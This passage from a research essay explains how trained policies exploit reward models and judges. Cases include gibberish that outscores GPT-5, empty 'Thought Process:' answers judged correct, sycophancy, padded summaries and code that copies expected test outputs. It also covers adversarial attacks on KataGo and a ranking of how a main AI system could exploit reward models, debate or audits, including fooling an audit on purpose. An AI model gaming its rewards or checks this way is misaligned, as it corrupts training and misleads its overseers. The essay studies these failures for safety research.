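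The protection depends on the number of dimensions and on the noise staying large. A policy centred on the spike would land within a distance $w$ of its centre on 8% of tries with one motor, but only about once in 38 trillion tries with ten. Policies often become less random as training proceeds. If the noise shrinks to the width of the spike, the spike raises the ten-motor policy's average score by up to about $0.03h$, and a policy that is already nearby may start to climb towards it. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) also found in practice that more random policies produce a smoother objective.

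None of this depends on the network's smoothness. A policy that stored a separate action for each situation in a table would have no smoothness, and it would still miss the same spikes if it explored with the same noise.

A chatbot explores by sampling different tokens, so its noise has no width to compare with that of a spike. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this kind of sampling as noise in the actions, contrasts it with noise in the parameters, and explains that both smooth the objective. Whether a chatbot learns an exploit depends on how often it writes it. If it does so once in 10,000 replies, a training run of 120,000 replies will contain about 12 examples to learn from. If the exploit needs 50 particular tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100, the chatbot will almost certainly never write it unless partial versions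 also raise the score.

### What a KL penalty allows

A KL penalty gives a second kind of protection. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a policy $\pi$ and its starting policy $\pi_0$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\right].$$

Its unit is the nat. A reply that is one nat less likely than another is about 2.7 times less likely. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximizes the average of $\widetilde R$ minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the best possible policy is

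$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\bigl(\widetilde R(s,a)/\beta\bigr).$$

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use this formula as an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The policy keeps its old preferences but multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. For any two replies $a$ and $b$,

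$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}+\frac{\widetilde R(a)-\widetilde R(b)}{\beta}.$$

If a piece of gibberish scores 26 points higher than a good answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the last term is 260 nats. That is enough to make up for the gibberish starting out $10^{113}$ times less likely than the answer.

Long gibberish is much less likely than that. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for a string of 133 tokens that a reward model would score highly. The string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the chatbot Llama 2, or about −10 nats per token. At that rate, a text of 2,048 tokens would have a log-probability below −20,000 nats. Repetitive gibberish is more likely, because language models give repeated text a higher probability, and if many similar strings score well, their probabilities add up. But for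 a single text of 2,048 tokens to have a log-probability above −260 nats, the starting model would have to give each token a probability of about 88% on average.

The result depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, a score advantage of 26 points would offset 2,600 nats, which is enough for a string as improbable as the one Kwa and colleagues found. Their string's advantage was only about 1.9 points, since it scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the starting model and gain only about 0.02 in average score.

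A slope has no such threshold. Suppose the number of times the philosophy chatbot mentions Nietzsche follows a roughly normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and each mention adds $g$ to the score. The best policy under the penalty then has the same spread but a higher mean, by

$$\frac{g s^2}{\beta}.$$

With $s=1$ and $g=\beta=0.1$, the chatbot adds one mention per reply on average, for a KL divergence of half a nat. If the student lowers $\beta$ to 0.01, it adds ten, and the divergence rises to 50 nats. Raising $\beta$ reduces the number of added mentions, but no finite $\beta$ brings it to zero.

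### Scores with heavy tails

A KL penalty can also fail to stop a policy from exploiting rare replies if their proxy scores are extreme enough. A distribution of scores has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a score $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy scores of the starting model's replies have a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the proxy's errors make the tail heavy, such a policy may be no better than the starting model by the true standard.

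The proof moves a little probability onto the highest-scoring replies. Suppose that the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and a policy raises it to $10/t$. The average score rises by at least about 10, and the cost is about

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{10/t}{t^{-3}}\right)=\frac{10}{t}\ln(10t^2)$$

nats. For $t=10{,}000$ this is 0.02 nats, and for $t=1{,}000{,}000$ it is 0.0003. If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would cost close to 10 nats however large $t$ was.

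The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training reaches them. In the example, the starting model would write a reply that scores above 10,000 once in a trillion attempts, so a policy that learns from its own samples would almost certainly never produce one to learn from. The two protections therefore complement each other here, because a penalty is weakest against the rare, enormous scores that sampling is most likely to miss.

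Existing reward models don't seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Scores for random tokens were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit if true quality has a light tail and no upper bound, and the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. But experiments have found that true quality eventually falls, so they suspect that the errors are not independent. Flattery is a plausible example, because it raises the score and makes the answer worse.

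### A policy trained to write gibberish

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested whether a policy can find extreme errors once these protections are removed. They attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model, built on Llama 3.1, that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The policy was an ordinary Llama chatbot of the same size. They trained it on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, without a KL penalty.

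Before passing each reply to the reward model, the researchers replaced its tokens using a fixed random shuffle of the chatbot's vocabulary. Each token always became the same other token, so when the chatbot wrote fluent English, the reward model received gibberish.

The training method was a standard one called GRPO. The chatbot writes eight replies to each prompt, with scores $R_1,\dots,R_8$, and each reply becomes more or less likely according to

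$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Because of the division, training makes a full-sized update to the chatbot towards the better replies even when all eight are terrible and their scores barely differ.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a second kind of remapping, in which they took the token numbers produced by Qwen, a chatbot from another family, and read them with Llama's vocabulary. They tested both policies on 100 new prompts, with eight replies to each, and compared the scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.

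| Text scored | Average score | Replies that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Shuffled vocabulary, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Shuffled vocabulary, after training | +43.78 | 100% |
| Wrong vocabulary, after training | +33.64 | 97.6% |

In one example, when prompted for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the trained policy produced repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" mixed with fragments of several languages. This output scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63. The attack also worked on a reward model built on Qwen, where the two policies averaged +14.81 and +16.86 and GPT-5 averaged +8.12.

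These errors are extreme, but it is less clear that they are narrow. The average score rose during training from far below that of random tokens, so the policy must have found a path along which the score improved. With the shuffled vocabulary, the worst of the eight replies to a prompt scored +42.78 on average and the best +44.54. Any variation that remained between the replies left their scores high, whereas it would have lowered them sharply if the peak in the score had been tiny.

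Another test found a much more abrupt change in score. Zhang and colleagues cut the wrong-vocabulary policy's replies short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and no piece of up to 1,792 tokens reached GPT-5's average. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the score rose from about +7 to over +30. An optimizer that built up the text from the beginning would have had little sign that it was nearing such a score. The policy didn't have to build replies this way, because training scored whole replies and so the policy could improve them as wholes.

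The remapping changed where the policy started but not how it learned. The policy was still a network trained by gradient steps at an ordinary learning rate, with whatever bias towards smooth functions that brings, and it still found text that the proxy wrongly scored far above any good answer. So if an ordinary chatbot doesn't end up writing such text, the smoothness of its network is probably not the reason. The chatbot starts with a strong preference for natural language, so it hardly ever samples gibberish, and a KL penalty discourages any drift towards it.

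Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparison run without the remapping, so their experiment doesn't measure how strong this protection is. But Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacking chatbot without remapping, and it still learned to insert gibberish against one reward model, so starting from natural language doesn't always prevent a policy from learning to produce gibberish.

### True quality rises and then falls

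Ordinary training can teach a policy to exploit a reward model while still writing natural language. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models as proxies on 100,000 comparisons labeled by this model, then optimized replies against each proxy and tracked the larger model's score.

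They used both direct and amortized optimization. For direct optimization they used best-of-n sampling, which moves a policy by

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

nats. For amortized optimization they trained the policy by reinforcement learning. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the true scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

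where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method (this $\beta$ is not the strength of a penalty). Both curves rise and then fall, a pattern called overoptimization. Best-of-n sampling reaches its peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and has lost the whole gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and has lost the whole gain about 2.7 times further out.

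The second curve peaked and then fell, whereas it should have kept rising if amortized optimization protected against a proxy's errors. Its peak true score was higher than that of best-of-n sampling, which gives some support to Millidge's view that a flawed reward model harms direct optimizers more. But the two methods gave fairly similar true scores at the same proxy score, so training's advantage was modest.

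The errors that lowered the true score in the best-of-n experiments were in fairly ordinary text. Even with 60,000 samples, the policy moves only about 10 nats from the starting model, so every reply that best-of-n sampling selected was one the starting model might plausibly write within 60,000 attempts. Long gibberish is thousands of nats further away. Best-of-n sampling is direct optimization, but it has no better chance of finding gibberish than a policy in training does.

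A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warned that this might depend on their training settings. The result fits the calculation for slopes, in which a penalty limits how far a policy moves but doesn't change its direction.

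Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. In their theoretical model, each possible reply has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all replies is relevant to any given prompt. They proved that after $M$ comparisons, a policy that moves by at most $K$ nats can gain no more than

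$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A policy therefore shouldn't move much further than about $\ln(pM)$ nats, because the comparisons contain too little information to guide it further. For 300,000 comparisons, this is at most about 13 nats. Adding comparisons helps very slowly, since doubling the achievable gain requires raising their number to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

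The experiments treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter judge as the true scores, and used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The theory treats replies as unrelated, so it doesn't account for smoothness and can't distinguish sharp spikes from gradual slopes.

Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a chatbot directly on human comparisons, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning described the results well. It also found that models with less capacity, or models kept closer to their starting point, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. A preference for simple functions seems to have made this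 error worse, because "longer is better" is a very simple rule.

### Gradient steps compared with random samples

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant considered two inputs with the same high proxy score, one found by random sampling and the other by following the proxy's gradient, and asked which is likely to be better by the true standard. He suspected that human approval might be a good guide to value among sampled plans but a poor one among plans optimized by local search, and he gave adversarial examples as one reason for concern.

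Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen tested this with very small networks. They trained one network on 1,023 random points and treated its output as the true value. They then trained a second network of the same design to imitate the first from only 50 points, and used it as the proxy. They drew a million random inputs, improved copies of them with 50 gradient steps on the proxy, and compared the true values of inputs whose proxy scores were nearly equal. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

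The inputs from gradient steps were fairly consistently worse than those from random sampling. But when the researchers trained the proxy to match the slopes of the true function instead of its values, gradient steps did better. For a local search, then, a proxy may need to get the direction of improvement right more than the exact score, because exploration noise does not hide slopes that point the wrong way.

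One detail of the set-up favours the argument from smoothness. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen first used untrained networks as the true function, but these were so smooth that the proxy learned them too easily. They then trained the true function on random data to make it more irregular. If people's values varied as smoothly as an untrained network's output, a proxy might need few examples to learn them. But the researchers searched over inputs directly rather than training a policy, so their results are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

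### A policy that stopped answering

The clearest case of a trained policy finding a plateau arose by accident. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions. A Qwen model ten times larger compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no, which gave a reward of 1 or 0. The training used 30,000 questions, four answers to each, and a KL penalty with coefficient 0.01.

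During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The researchers then tested the finished policy on 5,000 other questions, and 94% of its answers were just the words "Thought Process:". Most of the rest were similar openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these empty answers correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such phrases and symbols on other judges. On a set of school maths problems, the large Qwen model accepted a single colon as a correct answer 91% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted the colon 24% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 54% of the time. Variations on the phrases also worked, so the error covers a range of wordings as well as questions. The large Qwen model was much easier to fool than the one with 7 billion parameters. The researchers suspect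 that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the answer they are supposed to mark. When the researchers removed the question from the judge's instructions, the large model accepted none of the ten on the school maths problems.

Smoothness did not prevent this exploit, since the policy gave almost every question the same answer. The exploit was also easy to find through exploration, because language models often begin an answer this way and the policy only had to learn to stop there. The KL penalty was too weak to prevent it. Before the researchers rescaled the rewards, full credit for an answer could offset $1/0.01=100$ nats of divergence from the starting model. If the starting model would have written the phrase and stopped once in 10,000 answers, the exploit would have diverged by only about 9 nats.

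In another run shown by Zhao and colleagues, the policy kept writing full answers. Chance may determine whether a policy reaches the edge of a plateau early enough for training to reinforce it.

### Flattery, length and rigged tests

Exploits are usually less blatant. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots against reward models that stayed fixed throughout training, and measured three known exploits. These were sycophancy, where a chatbot abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees; excessive length in summaries; and gaming programming tasks by writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem, for instance by copying in the expected outputs. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

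| Measure | Before training | Trained without a KL penalty | Trained with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% |
| Average summary length | 142 tokens | 341 tokens | 261 tokens |
| Gaming of code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% |

Ordinary training found all three exploits (sycophancy, length and gaming), and results were similar in two other models. The penalty removed about two fifths of the increase in sycophancy and length and a quarter of the increase in gaming, but also about a quarter of the gain in helpfulness and two fifths of the gain in working programs. It limited good and bad changes alike, as one would expect when the proxy's score rises gradually toward both.

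Beigi and colleagues also trained a policy, called the Hacker, to exploit the reward model while evading a second network built to detect exploits. A Hacker trained only to game code tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, though its training did not directly reward sycophancy. Exploiting a proxy can therefore spread from one kind of task to another. When the researchers used the detector to lower the reward for suspicious replies in ordinary training, sycophancy fell to 36.4% and gaming to 18.4%, with no loss of working programs.

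### How much of the argument survives

The exploits that ordinary training has found are broad, contrary to the third step of the argument from smoothness, which holds that dangerous exploits are narrow optima. Flattery, long answers, gamed tests and a stock opening phrase each work on many prompts, so a smooth policy can adopt them. Smoothness may even help them spread, since a habit rewarded on one prompt tends to carry over to similar ones.

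The fourth step, that a trained policy will tend to miss narrow optima, is mostly right, but mainly because the policy never samples them and gets no signal that they exist, rather than because of smoothness. Whether it misses them therefore depends on the starting model and on how much the policy explores. When Zhang and colleagues changed the starting model, the same kind of network found gibberish that scored higher than every reference answer.

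Long training could also weaken the protection. A policy explores around its current behaviour, so replies that were once too unlikely to be sampled can become common if the score rises along the way. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so ten times as many steps would produce about a hundred times the divergence.

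Some broad exploits are easy to see, so a defender of the argument might consider them less dangerous than narrow ones. Anyone who read a few answers from Zhao and colleagues' policy would have noticed the problem, and the developers could have stopped the run. But flattery is harder to catch, because the people who check the replies may enjoy it too. A broad exploit can also become extreme. In the calculation for slopes, a tenfold weaker penalty raised the chatbot's extra mentions of Nietzsche from one to ten, and nothing in the proxy would have kept the number from rising further if the penalty had been weaker still.

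## Exploitable gaps in the policies themselves

A policy that has learned what usually works may respond badly when another player does something unusual. Researchers have tested this by training opponents to beat specific policies in simulated sports and in Go, a board game that programs play far better than any person. The opponents found gaps in nearly every policy they attacked, and retraining has not yet closed the most serious one.

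### How much an opponent can gain

Exploitability is the most that an opponent can gain by adapting to a fixed policy. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write it for a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let $v(\pi,\pi')$ be the average result for a policy $\pi$ against an opponent $\pi'$, and let $v^*$ be the result when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of $\pi$ is then

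$$v^*-\min_{\pi'}v(\pi,\pi').$$

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth 1 and a loss $-1$, $v^*$ is 0. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, gaining 0.25 per game on average, which is the policy's exploitability. A policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1 but breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, so average results against ordinary opponents can fail to reveal a very large weakness.

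Timbers and colleagues found an exploitable weakness in an agent playing Leduc poker, a game small enough to calculate the best possible opponent's play exactly. They trained the agent for 100,000 games with a standard reinforcement learning method. It lost 0.72 chips per game to a strong poker program, but the best possible opponent would have won about 2.39 chips per game from it, slightly more than from a player acting at random.

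Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can calculate the best possible opponent for a policy. Researchers instead train an opponent, and its gains against the policy give a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. Timbers and colleagues point out that exploitability doesn't distinguish a strong chess program with one losing line from a program that always resigns, so they also consider how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness.

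### Opponents that win by falling over

An adversarial policy is an agent trained to beat one fixed agent by exploiting its errors. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such agents for contests between simulated robots. Other researchers had already trained the robots for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each robot's policy and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning.

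In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner responded so badly that it failed to finish.

To find out why the adversarial blocker was winning, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The runner then did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of games, but won 99% against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way.

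Unfamiliar behaviour alone was rarely enough to win. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in this contest and in sumo wrestling, but 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. Humanoid robots, which have many joints to observe, were much more vulnerable than simpler four-legged ones. Retraining a robot against its attacker taught it to win, but a new attack found another opponent that beat the robot, this time by physically obstructing it.

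### Beating superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were clumsy compared with people, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself and, like AlphaGo, chooses its moves with a tree search guided by a neural network.

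The attacker used a similar design but played all its training games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the attacker exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost every game.

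Repeating the attack on the modified version of KataGo exposed a more serious weakness. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. The new attacker placed a small group of stones and let KataGo surround it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

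This attacker won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of games against the original program when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay the best professionals. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it had a beginner's rating after more than 2,300 public games on a Go server. The results therefore form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary players beat the attacker.

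A person can also carry out the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

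### Repairs and new attackers

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began repairing the program in December 2022. He started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program when the program examined 4,096 positions per move.

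*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other approaches. The first was nine rounds of training an attacker and then retraining KataGo to beat it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, trained from scratch. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which Wu had suggested might make large rings hard to judge, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

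The table gives the share of games won by ring attackers trained against each program.

| Program attacked | Attacker's wins at 4,096 positions per move | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 97% | |
| After 5 months of training on ring positions | 47% | |
| After 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| After 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and retraining | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | | 78% |

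These figures can't be used to rank the programs by robustness, because the researchers trained each attacker separately and stopped some runs early. Every repair worked against the attacks it was designed for. In early 2024, for example, Wu added positions from the two newest attackers to KataGo's training, and those attackers' win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to zero. A new attacker then beat the repaired program, using about 9% as much total training compute as KataGo.

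The result for the vision transformer rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never encounter a ring attack. They suggest training against more varied opponents.

They also think that enough different attacks might eventually produce a complete defence, but over the nine rounds, training the attackers took about 18 times as much computation as retraining KataGo. Methods that need less computation exist for other settings. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which doesn't train an attacker but searches directly for situations where a policy fails. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests networks that continue a sequence of game moves. At each turn, its attack picks the legal move that makes the network most likely to reply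 with an illegal one.

### More search during play

In Millidge's terms, KataGo's network is an amortized optimizer and its tree search is a direct optimizer. If search can find the right reply to any strange move, giving KataGo more search should compensate for the gaps in the network.

Letting the defender search more positions per move helps, but slowly. The original attacker's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 positions per move to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

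Part of this fall may come from the attacker, which plans as though KataGo played without search and so predicts a searching opponent less accurately. To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake and let it search for longer. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten when searching 1,600 positions per move, but it found a winning move in eight when searching 500,000. They also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move. It still chose a losing move in all five after searching a billion.

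The search rule helps explain why. At each of KataGo's turns, the search explores the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n_c}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the network's average estimate of the positions explored after the move, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the probability the network assigns to the move, $N$ is the number of visits to the current position, $n_c$ is the number of visits to the move, and $\alpha$ is a constant. If two moves have equal $\bar V$, the search visits them roughly in proportion to $\hat\pi$. A move that would save the ring but has a probability of 1% therefore gets only about 1% of the visits. The estimates in $\bar V$ come from the same network that evaluates rings incorrectly, so they become accurate only once the search gets close enough to the capture.

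Attackers can lengthen the gap between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the capture. The gap averaged 6.4 moves in games against KataGo with little search, and 8.4 moves when a more fully trained attacker played KataGo searching ten million positions per move. If a search considers three plausible replies at every turn, looking two moves further ahead takes nine times as much computation.

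Search does much better against shallow traps. One attacker trained against the program from the nine-round repair beat it 81% of the time when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% of the time when it searched 4,096. In the last step of the trap, the program made a harmless-looking connection that let the attacker capture the whole ring on the next move. Direct optimization compensates for a gap in the network when the damage appears within a few moves. When the damage comes later, the search relies on the amortized network's evaluations and inherits their errors.

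### A broad error with a sharp edge

The ring weakness has one feature of a sharp exploit, which is that the network's output is steep when distance is measured by the number of changed stones. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring. The best move stayed the same and the score changed by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

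But the error is broad. In the terms used for reward models, it is a plateau with a steep edge. The ring can be large or small, in a corner or at the side of the board, and can contain many different shapes. If the error had depended on one exact arrangement of stones, a person could not have learned it from game records and used it against several programs.

Wu suggests that the error arises because the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone along a group. In a ring, that information would travel all the way round, and the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. If he is right, the error is systematic, because the network has learned a rule that works for ordinary groups and applies it to a rare kind where it fails. A stronger preference for simple functions would not obviously prevent this, and might encourage it.

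The errors that remain after repairs are harder to classify. All the ring attacks look alike to people, and a person who can stop one can stop the rest. The retrained networks stopped the variants they had encountered but lost to new ones. One new attacker built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining had shrunk the vulnerable area and forced the attacker to be more precise. Retraining may therefore have split one wide vulnerable area into smaller ones.

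KataGo's tendency to pass too early was an even broader weakness. An earlier version playing without search lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves, so the error could be found without an optimizer.

These results show that a policy can be very good on average and still fail badly over whole families of situations. The attackers looked for situations where KataGo would make a mistake, and its moves there were often ordinary ones, such as connecting two groups. Even if smoothness makes a policy avoid extreme actions, that doesn't protect it when the ordinary action is wrong.

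### When the exploited network is a helper

FAR.AI, a research non-profit that several of the Go researchers worked for, extended the argument to safety methods in *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*. Most plans for making an advanced AI system safe use helper networks, such as reward models, to train or check it. If even a superhuman Go program has exploitable gaps, these helpers probably have them too, and the main system might exploit them.

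FAR.AI judged this risk by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. Its ability depends on how much computing power it can use to find an exploit and how much it knows about the helper. Its incentive depends mainly on whether exploiting the helper would earn it a better score in training.

| Training or checking scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
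|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone. In debate, one version of this, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Scalable oversight and reward models both supply the score that training raises, so there is a strong incentive to exploit their flaws. Imitation learning rewards only matching human examples, but it is limited to roughly human performance.

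Imitative amplification starts with a model that imitates people and extends it to harder questions by letting it ask copies of itself smaller ones. The model has a reason to avoid confusing the copies with its questions, so its incentive to exploit them is low. But its ability to exploit them is high because it has detailed information about its own weaknesses. One bad answer could also spread through the whole chain of questions.

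An auditing tool checks a system without supplying a training score. Developers can still create some selection pressure to pass the audit if they use the results to decide which training runs to abandon.

FAR.AI calls the ranking subjective, and parts of it are questionable. It gives reinforcement learning a single rating, but the gibberish experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggested that the errors a policy finds depend heavily on its starting point and on any KL penalty. Two chatbots trained by the same scheme could therefore differ greatly in their ability to exploit a reward model.

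The Go attackers also had advantages that a system in training may lack. The original ring attacker played about a million games against frozen opponents. Developers, by contrast, can keep correcting a reward model during training, and the nine-round experiment showed that repairing a known weakness takes far fewer resources than finding a new one. However, a bad answer that fools the raters is harder to notice than a successful attack in Go, which is always obvious because every game ends with a clear winner.

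The incentives also differ. A Go attacker earns reward only by beating its victim, whereas a chatbot can raise its reward model score by giving better answers as well as by exploiting the model's errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose at first and then fell as optimization continued, so the incentive to exploit a reward model may matter most once real improvements become harder to find.

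Giving debate the same rating as a plain reward model is also questionable, because a debater can win by exposing its opponent's tricks, which gives at least one model a reason to report an exploit. FAR.AI responds that this kind of oversight can't protect against an argument that fools both the human judge and the overseeing model.

For auditing tools, the risk depends on how often developers act on the results. If they train ten systems and keep the one with the best audit score, the formula for best-of-n sampling gives a shift of about 1.4 nats, which is very little optimization compared with a full training run. But this calculation assumes that the systems are not trying to pass. FAR.AI notes that a system with long-term aims that knew about the audit might try to fool it, though it would have little chance to practise.

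The ranking also doesn't cover attacks from outside the system. KataGo's network learns which moves to suggest by imitating the results of its own search, and FAR.AI considers imitation one of the least risky schemes. This training doesn't reward KataGo for exploiting a helper, but a beginner-level opponent can still beat it.

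## Whether exploitable regions matter when nothing searches for them

Nearly all the failures described so far came from a search. Attackers followed gradients to find adversarial images, trained opponents to beat Go programs, or trained chatbots to raise a score. Someone could accept this evidence and still think it has little bearing on a system that runs no such search, because that system may never receive the inputs on which it fails.

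### The premises of the reply

Set out in full, the reply needs four premises:

1. People find adversarial examples through a search aimed at a network's errors.
2. Without such a search, inputs like these almost never turn up.
3. A system in ordinary use runs no search of this kind, and nobody runs one against it.
4. Errors that almost never turn up do little harm.

People mostly find adversarial examples by deliberately searching for them. Carlini explains in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that there is basically one way to make them, gradient descent. But broader errors take less effort to find. An early version of KataGo lost to random legal moves, and Wu and colleagues disrupted reward models with edits they chose by hand. Images built to fool one network also often fool another, so a system can encounter adversarial examples even if nobody searched for them on that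 system.

Whether bad inputs turn up by chance depends on the shape of the region they occupy. Adding random noise to a photograph almost never changes a classifier's label, even when a flat decision boundary is nearby. But a policy can accidentally reach a broad region where the reward is wrongly high, as the one that learned to answer "Thought Process:" probably did.

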